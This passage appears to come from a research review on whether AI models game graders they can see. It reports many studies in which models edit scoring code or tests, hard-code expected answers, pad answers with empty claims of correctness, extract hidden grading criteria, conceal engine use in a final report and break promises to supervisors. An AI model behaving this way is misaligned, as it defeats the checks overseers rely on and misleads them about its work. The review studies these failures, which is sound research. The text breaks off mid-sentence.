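The main comparison below includes supervised training, in which the student learns to reproduce answers the teacher wrote with the rubric in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer and was instructed to quote supporting text and give no credit for mere claims of correctness.

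| Training | HealthBench, 3B | HealthBench, 7B | ResearchQA, 3B | ResearchQA, 7B | RubricHub Science, 3B | RubricHub Science, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.620 | 0.651 |
| Supervised only | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.540 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.682 |
| Distillation only | 0.495 | 0.582 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.705 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.815 |
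| Distillation, then GRPO | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.829 |

Distillation followed by GRPO scored highest in every column. It also scored highest on HealthBench with the Llama student, at 0.634, compared with 0.602 for GRPO alone and 0.526 for supervised training followed by GRPO. Wang and colleagues think the supervised students had less room to improve because their word choices had become less varied, and GRPO needs variety among the sampled answers.

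On RubricHub Science, the ranking of the simpler methods depended on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, grading strictly, scored distillation alone above GRPO alone. GRPO may have earned some of its points from its training judge for answers that a stricter grader would not have credited, although the two judges also differ in other ways.

Both Qwen students also beat GPT-5 on RubricHub Science, with longer answers. A model with three billion parameters is unlikely to know more science than GPT-5. It has more likely learned what this collection of rubrics rewards, which would make the scores in the last two columns a poor measure of whether a reader would prefer its answers.

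### The flagged answers

Wang and colleagues checked directly for one form of gaming in answers sampled during GRPO training on RubricHub Science. They searched for phrases that mentioned the rubric or asserted that the answer was correct, well structured or an appropriate length. After 600 steps, the search flagged 75.2% of answers from the student that started with supervised training and 1.7% from the student that started with distillation.

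The same judge, Qwen3-32B, then marked the flagged answers again, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The supervised student's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average. The distilled student's average went from 0.894 to 0.889.

The supervised student's score fell, which is strong evidence that the judge had been rewarding empty claims. The other student's score held steady, but this is much weaker evidence that it wasn't gaming the judge, because only flagged answers were marked again. With 1.7% of answers flagged, the average could have dropped by at most 0.017, even if every flagged answer was worthless. The search also looked for the supervised student's habit, so it would have missed a student that padded its answers with loosely relevant facts.

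Wang and colleagues suggest that the student may have learned to vouch for its own answers from the teacher that wrote its supervised examples. The teacher saw the criteria and their weights, and its prompt told it to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. Some of its answers may still have claimed to meet the criteria. If the student learned to do the same, and the judge accepted such claims as evidence, GRPO would have reinforced them. By step 600, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so in those groups the rubric reward did not distinguish answers that gave a derivation from answers that only claimed to.

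A second experiment tested whether the order to maximise the score caused the gaming. The researchers dropped that order from the teacher's prompt and asked for a complete answer based on the rubric. Under GRPO, the student trained on the new examples learned a different trick and wrote instructions for an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, supplied neither, and received 30 points out of 30. At step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of its answers, and fresh marking lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The order to maximise the score therefore can't be the whole cause.

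Both students had a teacher that read the rubric. They differed in how the teacher's knowledge reached them, through finished texts or through word probabilities. The count leaves out two controls that Wang and colleagues trained elsewhere in the paper: a student that went straight to GRPO with no teacher, and a student that learned from answers written without the rubric. Without them, we can't tell whether the gaming came from the rubric in the teacher's prompt, from supervised training in general, or from a weak judge that almost any policy would learn to fool in time. The paper also doesn't say which student model produced the 75.2%.

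In the main table, the students that began with supervised training trail on the same benchmark by 0.053 with three billion parameters and by 0.014 with seven billion, far less than the gap between 0.404 and 0.889. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the two measurements differ in several ways. The table uses fresh answers to 500 held-out questions, sampled with settings that favour the model's likeliest wording, while the regraded answers came from training. The table also relies on GPT-4o-mini, the judge that often kept giving credit for deleted content in Fan and Yoon's experiment. Its instructions let it withdraw credit only when it was highly confident of a clear case. It may have been too lenient to catch a serious problem in the table's answers, or the training answers may be much worse than what the finished model writes. Regrading the table's answers with a strong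 judge would settle which.

### How the rubric reaches a student that never reads it

At the start of self-distillation, teacher and student are the same model, so any difference between their probabilities comes from the rubric. For a possible next word $v$, the difference is

$$s_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid q,R,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid q,y_{<t})}$$

If the rubric raises the chance of opening with a question about age from 1% to 50%, the difference in log-probability for that opening is ln 50, or about 3.9. For a word that is equally likely either way, it is zero. Training changes the student most where the rubric makes the most difference, so the rubric shapes the student's weights even though the student never reads it. Robert and Qader describe the same quantity in mathematics, where it rewards words that the solution already implies. *Leaky Students* (2026), which studies whether an outsider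 can tell what data such a student trained on, makes the same point about teachers that read a reference answer. The student never trains to reproduce the answer, but the answer still influences it through the teacher's probabilities.

This is an ordinary goal of the method. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) connects it with context distillation, which makes the behaviour produced by a prompt permanent. How much the student learns depends on how much of the rubrics' content applies across questions. Rezaei and colleagues tested the student on new questions whose rubrics weren't used in training, so it couldn't have learned the specific facts in those rubrics. It kept about 20% of the lift in medicine and 11% in science. This must have come from knowledge that many questions share, or from habits that many rubrics reward, such as covering more points. The scores don't distinguish the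 two, but the rise from 16 to 26 claims per answer suggests that habits contributed.

Developers can choose which criteria to give only to the teacher. *RISED* (2026), a method for AI agents, gives only the teacher the criteria that describe good behaviour, but puts the criteria that describe faults in the training prompt, which the student is also given. At test time, the student is given none of the rubric.

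*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* proposes choosing a teacher by whether following it moves the student in the direction that raises the student's own expected reward, regardless of how well the teacher scores with the privileged information. That would screen out shortcuts that only a model that sees the rubric can use. It wouldn't help with anything the rubric leaves out, because the reward would leave it out too.

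Self-distillation also trains the student to close a gap much like the self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. In their medical run with the strong judge, answers didn't improve as the gap closed, and something similar could happen to a distilled student. The Apple researchers found little change on general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness, but none of the three teams asked anyone who hadn't read the rubric to compare whole answers.

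The student can learn a rubric's errors from the teacher just as it learns the good advice. If a rubric wrongly lists a harmless symptom among the danger signs of fever, the teacher will favour mentioning it, and the student may then frighten parents whose prompts contain no rubric. The Apple researchers warn that inaccurate, incomplete or malicious rubrics could pass harmful guidance to a student in this way. Self-distillation has no judge during training, and a judge that later used the same rubric would give credit for the mistake.

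## Models that can see their grader, and models that guess at it

Software research comes closer than rubric research to isolating the effect of a visible grader. Programmers check code with automated tests, which run it on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected value. Researchers can let a model edit those tests, let it only read them, or hide them.

A test resembles a prompt-specific criterion such as "about 150 mEq" because both contain the answer to one case. But a program checks the result exactly, so there is no lenient judge to fool. A model with file access can also sometimes change the tests, whereas a model that reads a rubric can't rewrite its judge. Most of this research examines finished models without training them further, so it is better evidence of a visible grader's immediate effect than of its effect over thousands of training steps.

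### A 43-fold difference

The starkest figure comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks. It found gaming in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which is more than 43 times the HCAST rate. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the score every time. Its methods included changing the scoring code and copying answers that the scorer had stored.

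METR suggested that visibility might be the reason. On RE-Bench tasks, the model could read the entire scoring function, the code that computes its score. This made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to consider bypassing it.

METR's other possible explanations are that RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two collections use different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. METR also searched for gaming differently in each collection. On HCAST, it had another model flag suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, staff investigated unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming. Reading every run turned up far more cases, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Some of the 43-fold difference may therefore come from METR's closer search on RE-Bench.

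Models and their rates of gaming have changed a lot since then. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more gaming by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffolding. A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The newest figures, from December 2026, come from a test by the safety company Gray Swan with 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

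None of these newer tests varies what the model can see. They show that gaming rates differ between models about as much as they did between METR's two sets of tasks, so an effect measured only on o3 may not hold for a model that rarely games any task.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied models' access to the tests. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to classify 7 as not prime. The prompt told the model to follow the instructions and to stop and report any test that was wrong. Any program that passed had therefore broken the instructions, so the pass rate was also the gaming rate.

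On tasks drawn from real software projects, where each model could use several tools and work across many files, GPT-5 gamed the tests 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong. On short contest problems altered in the same way, it did so 2.9% of the time. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

For the project-based tasks, the researchers compared three levels of access:

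- **Read and edit.** This was the default.
- **Read only.** Models could still see the expected values but could no longer change them. Gaming fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on editing. Other kinds of gaming continued.
- **Hidden.** Successful gaming fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Read-only access restored that loss.

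Read-only tests are the nearest software equivalent of a visible rubric, since the model knows what the grader will check and can't alter it. The comparison with hidden tests is weaker evidence that visibility increases gaming than it looks, because part of the result follows from the design. A model that can't see the false test about 7 has no reason to write a program that gets 7 wrong, so its correct program fails the test. The hidden condition shows that models couldn't pass a false test they hadn't read, but not how many would have tried.

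This is still informative about rubrics, because a false test resembles a criterion that lists the wrong dose of sodium bicarbonate. A policy that can't read the criterion will rarely write that dose. *ImpossibleBench* suggests that a model that can read it will often write the wrong dose, even when told to report the mistake. The pressure was probably greater in the software tasks, though, because models had up to ten submissions and learned after each one which tests had failed. Allowing more than one submission raised the average gaming rate from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on unaltered tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

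Hiding a rubric, like hiding tests, also lowers honest performance. Tests and rubric criteria both clarify what the instructions left vague, so hiding either one removes useful information along with the temptation to game it.

### When the tests are right

Most real tests don't contradict the task. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems. The agents could read and edit the test files, but the researchers held out up to 30% of each problem's tests, with a maximum of ten, without telling the agents. A program written only to satisfy the visible tests should fail the held-out ones.

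Nine of the problems were ambiguous. In some, several answers were valid but the tests accepted only one. In others, the tests broke the problem's rules. The rates below are for solutions with test answers written into the code.

| Agent | Clear problems (145) | Ambiguous problems (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

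The right-hand column is based on only four, three and two problems, so the ranking of the agents means little. The difference between the columns is harder to dismiss. All three agents could see and change the tests throughout, and they hardly ever wrote in the answers when an honest solution could pass. If rubrics work the same way, policies are most likely to game the criteria they can't meet honestly, such as one that requires a melting point the policy doesn't know.

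Claude Code also gave partial solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems, handling many cases with a shortcut such as searching small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify these solutions as misaligned but not as blatant gaming. Of the behaviors in these experiments, they are the most similar to an answer that mentions a child's weight without giving a dose.

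The hidden tests were an imperfect way to detect gaming. Three of Claude's partial solutions passed every test because the hidden tests came from the same limited collection as the visible ones. A few honest attempts failed one hidden test through an ordinary mistake. Model judges that read the code did better on clear problems. Hidden tests can't detect a program that exploits gaps they share with the visible tests, just as a second judge with the same rubric can't detect padding.

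### Training with the tests in view

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained small models on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model sees the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both, which makes gaming possible. Training rewards passing the test. The researchers separately check the arithmetic, which the model's edits can't affect, and count a run as gaming when the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong.

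Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to game the test. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though they could see and edit the test.

The researchers then added a stage that many developers use, in which the models imitated about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. The researchers had kept only answers that passed the test, as is usual, but 1.2% of those had passed by gaming. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six that had behaved well, then learned to game within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By the end, it gamed 96.3% of puzzles when it always wrote its most likely answer. Llama-3.1-8B went through the same training and almost never gamed.

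When the researchers removed the gamed examples before imitation training, the same Qwen model's gaming rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, its best result in any condition. The tests were equally visible in both runs, and the imitation data differed by roughly one example in eighty.

In Wang and colleagues' study, a small share of bad examples might also explain why the student that imitated finished texts gamed so much more than the other student. But the researchers didn't count how many of the teacher's texts contained empty claims.

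The gaming also carried over when Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on ordinary programming problems, each with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that had gamed them rose from 4% to 41%. The models had learned to tamper with a test file, but on the new problems they wrote the visible answers into their code, which suggests that they had learned something broader than one way of gaming tests.

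Khalifa and colleagues never train a model with the tests hidden. They acknowledge that hiding the tests would block the kind of gaming they examined, but leave open whether other kinds would replace it.

Models also follow visible scoring rules outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one, the model reads that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will earn the most points, then answers the question. That setting produced some of the highest gaming rates of the eight. The paper also compares four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

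The multiple-choice setting is similar to putting a rubric in the prompt, because the scoring rule is plain text and the model has nothing to edit. The prompt is also strange, so a model that picks the wrong answer may be gaming or may have taken the sentence about points as an instruction.

### Looking for a grader that is out of sight

Hiding a grader could also backfire if models respond by searching for it, as *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) suggests. The benchmark gives agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. Agents can practise on some cases, then a separate program that they can't reach marks the finished work on hidden ones.

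Fourteen models each ran every task eight times, for 2,912 trials in all. Model reviewers read every trial, and people checked each suspected case by hand. They found attempts to exploit the benchmark in 38 trials (1.3%), with rates for individual models ranging from zero to 5.3%. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, and searches for the hidden answers failed.

That 1.3% includes every kind of exploit, and many had nothing to do with looking for the grader. In ten of the 38 trials, agents submitted stored copies of worked examples that the task had given them. So there is little evidence that hiding the grader makes agents search for it, at least when they can't access it. The study also didn't test agents with a visible grader, so there is nothing to compare the 1.3% with.

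Other tests have found much more searching. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of one software benchmark in about 80% of its attempts, using various methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol use its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. These models, tasks and safeguards all differ from those in *OWE-Bench*, so the gap between 80% and 1.3% can't be attributed to any one of them. One relevant difference is whether an agent can reach the hidden grader with some effort or the grader is on another machine.

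A model trained against a hidden rubric usually has no files to search. The risk of finding the rubric is greater for agents with access to a computer, because their developers may store it where the agents can read it.

*OWE-Bench* also measured a problem that involves no cheating, in which agents fit their work too closely to the practice cases they can see. Cole and colleagues scored each finished piece of work on both the practice cases and the hidden ones, and the practice scores were 18 points higher on average. The gap was 12 points without two tasks whose practice cases deliberately came from a different setting. On software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

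A developer could copy this design with rubrics. The policy would see half the criteria, the judge would score all of them, and the difference between the policy's scores on the two halves would show how far it had written for the criteria it saw. On the fever question, a policy might see the criteria about age and danger signs and then lose points on the hidden criteria about dose and aspirin. This test would miss any fault that neither half covers.

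### Telling the model what the task is for

Some apparent gaming may be misunderstanding. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (November 2026), Hoang repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess", and a chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned it in its final report.

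Hoang thought the wording was unclear because developers train Astra to use tools, so Astra might count tools as part of its ability. He linked the phrase to a short definition, according to which the test concerned what a player can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The definition didn't forbid using the engine. Astra read it, played all five games without the engine, and lost them all.

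Five games is a small sample. A model that still used the engine in 40% of games would avoid it in all five about 8% of the time. Hoang then tried 41 prompts three times each and tested the five most promising in another ten games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten, and with the other four wordings the model used it in zero to three games. A reader, Brendan Long, objected that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because a user has to find the right wording before seeing the failure.

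All of these prompts used the same scoring rule, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Astra gave up the points for winning once the prompt made clear what the test was meant to measure.

Other experiments have added a sentence or an option and left the task alone, with mixed results.

| Model | What the researchers added or changed | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, METR's 2025 test | "Use only methods the designer likely intended", in substance | 80% | 95% |
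| o3, false tests | Report a wrong test and don't fit the code to it | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, false tests | The same | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, false tests in large projects | A way to stop and ask for a person | 54% | 9% |
| Astra, chess | A definition of "your own ability" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, a tempting task | The benchmark measures agents' behaviour | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the same task | The same | 34% | 7% |

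The first row covers 20 runs for each prompt, so 80% is 16 runs and 95% is 19. Asking o3 not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and asking it not to "reward hack" lowered it to 70%. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to game a task matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. A definition can't help when a model can already identify what the user wants but does something else.

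The middle rows come from Zhong and colleagues. Their two loosest prompts allow a small but direct comparison, because one told the model to implement the function "and pass all tests" and the other left those words out. GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85% of the time with both. Dropping those words made little difference, but telling the models what to do about a wrong test made a large difference. The option of asking a person affected Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the OpenAI models.

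Instructions that only forbid gaming can do harm during training. When Khalifa and colleagues added rules to their prompts against changing the tests, gaming fell below 20%. But under the stricter version of these rules, the model stopped solving the puzzles altogether.

The last two rows are the hardest to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post that its pseudonymous author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) added a line to the top of the prompt saying that the benchmark measures how agents behave. Fable 5.2 gamed far less with this line in the prompt, even though it describes only what is being scored and not what the user wants. A model that cared about the user's purpose would have had no reason to change its behaviour. Fable 5.2 may have gamed less because it took good behaviour to be what earned marks.

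The chess games are open to the same doubt. Astra may have respected the purpose of the test, or it may have concluded that the graders were watching for engine use. Its behavior would look the same in either case, and the next study was an attempt to distinguish the two explanations.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. If the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model does good work and may never game anything. Reward-seeking models and models that do not seek reward behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

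The researchers found that stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable experiment, because models may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised a stated conflict between grader and users as a trap and wrote the code that users would prefer. Experiments with visible rubrics may have the same problem, since a model that suspects a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

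So the researchers changed what the model believed by training it on invented documents. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a harmless choice of coding style, such as two equivalent ways of building a list, or single or double quotation marks.
2. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, in which the grader prefers the first style. Generate as many in which another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the second.
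3. Train one copy of the model on both sets.
4. Train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of the grader, and count how often each uses the first style.

The documents describe what each party prefers but not how a model behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The opposing authority is necessary because, in early trials, models that learned only the grader's preference sometimes inferred that users wanted the same thing, and then followed it for the users' sake.

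The measure is the gap

$$\text{gap}=p_1-p_2$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of outputs in the first style from the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ is the share from the copy that learned the reverse. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Since a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, the researchers also compare log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

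To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, the gap favoured the party each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early versions to late ones. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

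The researchers repeated the experiment with a higher-stakes choice. The model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without the tool. The researchers used documents to teach one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap | Log-odds gap |
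|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing than when it rewarded honesty, by a factor of nearly 70 in the late version and about two in the early version. When the grader rewarded finishing, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before any of this training. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior much more. One reading is that the model was already acting as if finishing was what counted.

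Training a model to game had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to game its tasks. That version's average gap on the list-building style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a much smaller shift in a second model, Kimi K2.5. Redwood had judged that this model took up gaming less fully, so a sound measure should show a smaller shift.

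The o3 results come from unfinished models that users never had access to, and they mostly cover programming. The increase appeared on only some tasks. The researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but they can't rule out that some feature of the documents made one party more persuasive than the other.

The study is most relevant to published rubrics. Its model learned what a grader rewards from documents in its training text, and web pages that describe a public benchmark's criteria would reach a model the same way. The study used far more text, about ten million tokens for each preference, so a few stray copies of a rubric might have no comparable effect. Still, the model changed its behaviour on tasks whose prompts never mentioned a grader.

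The results suggest that the same rubric in a prompt could affect different models differently. From the item "Bases the dose on the child's weight", a model can learn both what a parent needs to know and that mentioning weight earns three points. A model at the early stage of o3's training might mostly attend to what the parent needs, and one at the late stage to the points. If training continues, the reward still ultimately determines the model's behavior, as it did when Zhang and colleagues reversed the scores in their prompts.

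A direct test would give two copies of a model the same fever criteria. One prompt would present them without weights, as what a parent in this position needs, and the other would present them with weights, as the marking scheme. People who had never seen the criteria would then compare the answers. If the second copy's answers scored higher on the rubric but these readers preferred the first copy's, the harm would come from learning how answers are marked, not what they should cover.

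## When announcing the test helps: models from economics

Teachers, tax authorities, police forces and developers who train on rubrics can't check everything, so they have to decide whether to say in advance what they will check. In economists' models of this choice, secrecy is sometimes the worse option.

### Ten facts and four questions

Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), published in a journal as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), starts with police on a road. If there are few police and drivers don't know where they are, the chance of a fine on any given mile is so small that drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers at least slow down there. When there are many police, secrecy works better because it keeps drivers to the limit on every mile, while an announcement tells them where they can safely speed.

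An exam works the same way. Suppose there are $n$ facts worth knowing and the exam has $m$ questions, each about a different fact. A student loses $K$ for every question they can't answer, and learning a fact costs them $V$ in time and effort. Students who don't know which facts will come up learn a fact, and therefore every fact, only if

$$V<\frac{m}{n}K$$

If $V<K$, students who know the questions learn those $m$ facts and nothing else. Announcing the questions therefore produces more learning when $V$ lies between $\frac{m}{n}K$ and $K$.

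Suppose an exam covers four out of ten facts, at one point each. If a student doesn't know which four, each fact is worth an expected 0.4 points. If the student knows which four, each of those is worth a full point and the other six are worth nothing. If the teacher says only that the four will come from a list of seven, each fact on the list is worth an expected 4/7 of a point, or about 0.57. The table shows how many facts the student learns in each case.

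| Cost of learning one fact | Told nothing | Given a list of seven | Told the exact four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the teacher announces the questions, the first student learns six fewer facts and the second learns four more. The second student learns even more with the list of seven. The third would rather fail than study, whatever the teacher says. Lazear's general version allows lists of any length. His real-world example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

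In practice, some facts are harder to learn than others. Lazear gives an example with 100 facts, ten questions, a penalty of 0.5 and learning costs that range from 0 to 1. If most of the facts are hard to learn, his figures imply that a student learns 2.5 facts on average when told the questions and 0.25 when not. If most are easy, the student learns 7.5 when told and 9.75 when not. If the costs are spread evenly, telling the student makes no difference. He concludes that teachers should say more about the exam when the students are younger or find learning hard, and when the material is most difficult. They should say less when testing is cheap enough to cover a lot of the material.

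Exam scores don't show which policy produced more learning. The student with a cost of 0.3 scores four out of four either way, but knows ten facts when the questions are kept secret and only four when they are announced. Announcing the questions never lowers the average score in this model, even when it cuts learning by more than half. For the same reason, a rise in rubric score after an AI model is shown the rubric doesn't establish whether its work improved overall.

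Lazear also assumes that a student can answer a question only by learning the fact. Students in his model cannot bluff, for example by mentioning a child's weight without giving a dose, so we can use it to predict when disclosure narrows learning but not when it encourages bluffing.

### Effort goes where the points are

Lazear's teacher could have tested any of the ten facts, but some goals are hard to test at all. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker who divides their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

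Suppose the test measures the teaching of basic skills perfectly. The best bonus for each unit of that teaching is then

$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\,d$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of one more unit of basic-skills teaching, $B_2$ is the value of one more unit of teaching that no test measures, and $d$ is how much unmeasured teaching each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1 and $d$ is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If $B_2$ is 2 instead, the formula gives −0.2. A teacher could easily lower test scores to collect a negative bonus, so the school does best to pay no bonus, even though basic skills are valuable and the test is accurate.

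A fixed salary can work in this model because people do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it among tasks. By the same reasoning, if a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether they pay attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract is a flat fee.

Medical rubrics fit this pattern closely, since Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gave more complete but less correct answers. The economic model is a reason to weaken the incentive, which a developer can do by stopping training early, as Goel and colleagues did, or by no longer awarding points for minor inclusions that compete with accuracy for space in the answer.

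Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker always knows the terms of the contract, so their model can't say whether hiding the terms would help.

### Keeping the weights secret

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which parts of the syllabus their exam would cover, so that they would have to prepare for all of it. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when that argument holds.

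In this model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer wants a balance of both. One task is easier than the other, but only the worker knows which. If the employer pays the same rate for each, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would fix this, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering workers a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because at least one type of worker will pick a contract that rewards the easier task and do only that task.

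The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns the higher rate, and reveal the result only after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both as insurance. In the simplest case, where the task that loses the toss earns nothing, the gap between the effort on the two tasks is

$$e_{\text{easy}}-e_{\text{hard}}=\frac{\ln\lambda}{r\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cost of effort on the harder task divided by its cost on the easier one, $r$ is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, and $\beta$ is the pay rate for the winning task. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1.2, $\beta$ is 1 and $r$ is 4. The worker puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. A worker with a known, equal rate for both tasks and the same total cost of effort puts 0.45 into the easier task and none into the harder one. If $r$ falls to 0.4, the coin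 toss no longer helps, and the worker puts all effort into the easier task.

Workers want extra pay for bearing this risk, so secrecy isn't free. Ederer and colleagues show that a known pay rate does better in any of these cases:

- the employer knows which task the worker finds easier;
- the worker finds both equally easy;
- the worker doesn't mind risk enough to hedge;
- the employer doesn't care enough about balance.

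Secrecy works better for the employer when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate. It also works better when errors in measuring the two tasks are tiny or nearly always go in the same direction, provided the employer cares enough about balance between them. These results assume simple pay formulas. If contracts could be arbitrarily complex, an open one could give the worker the same incentives for less money.

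Ederer and colleagues extend the model to jobs with many tasks, where the employer rewards a few tasks chosen at random. This reduces measurement and encourages workers to balance their effort across tasks. The best number of tasks to reward falls as balance becomes more important. A developer could do much the same by grading each answer on a random part of its rubric.

### When a known rule leads to real effort

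Computer scientists study similar problems in what they call strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a decision rule. Most early work treated every such change as cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish effort that improves the person from effort that improves only the score, and ask when a rule that everyone knows can lead people to make the first kind.

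In the main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to each, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 marks to one. Gaming is then the faster way to raise either mark alone. But ten hours of study add 20 marks to each, and matching that would take 6.7 hours of cheating and another 6.7 of copying, or about 13 hours in total.

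Now suppose that cheating and copying add 5 marks an hour. The student can match ten hours of study with four hours of cheating and four of copying, and has two hours left over. No grading scheme that gives credit for higher marks will make this student study. In general, the teacher can induce full studying only if

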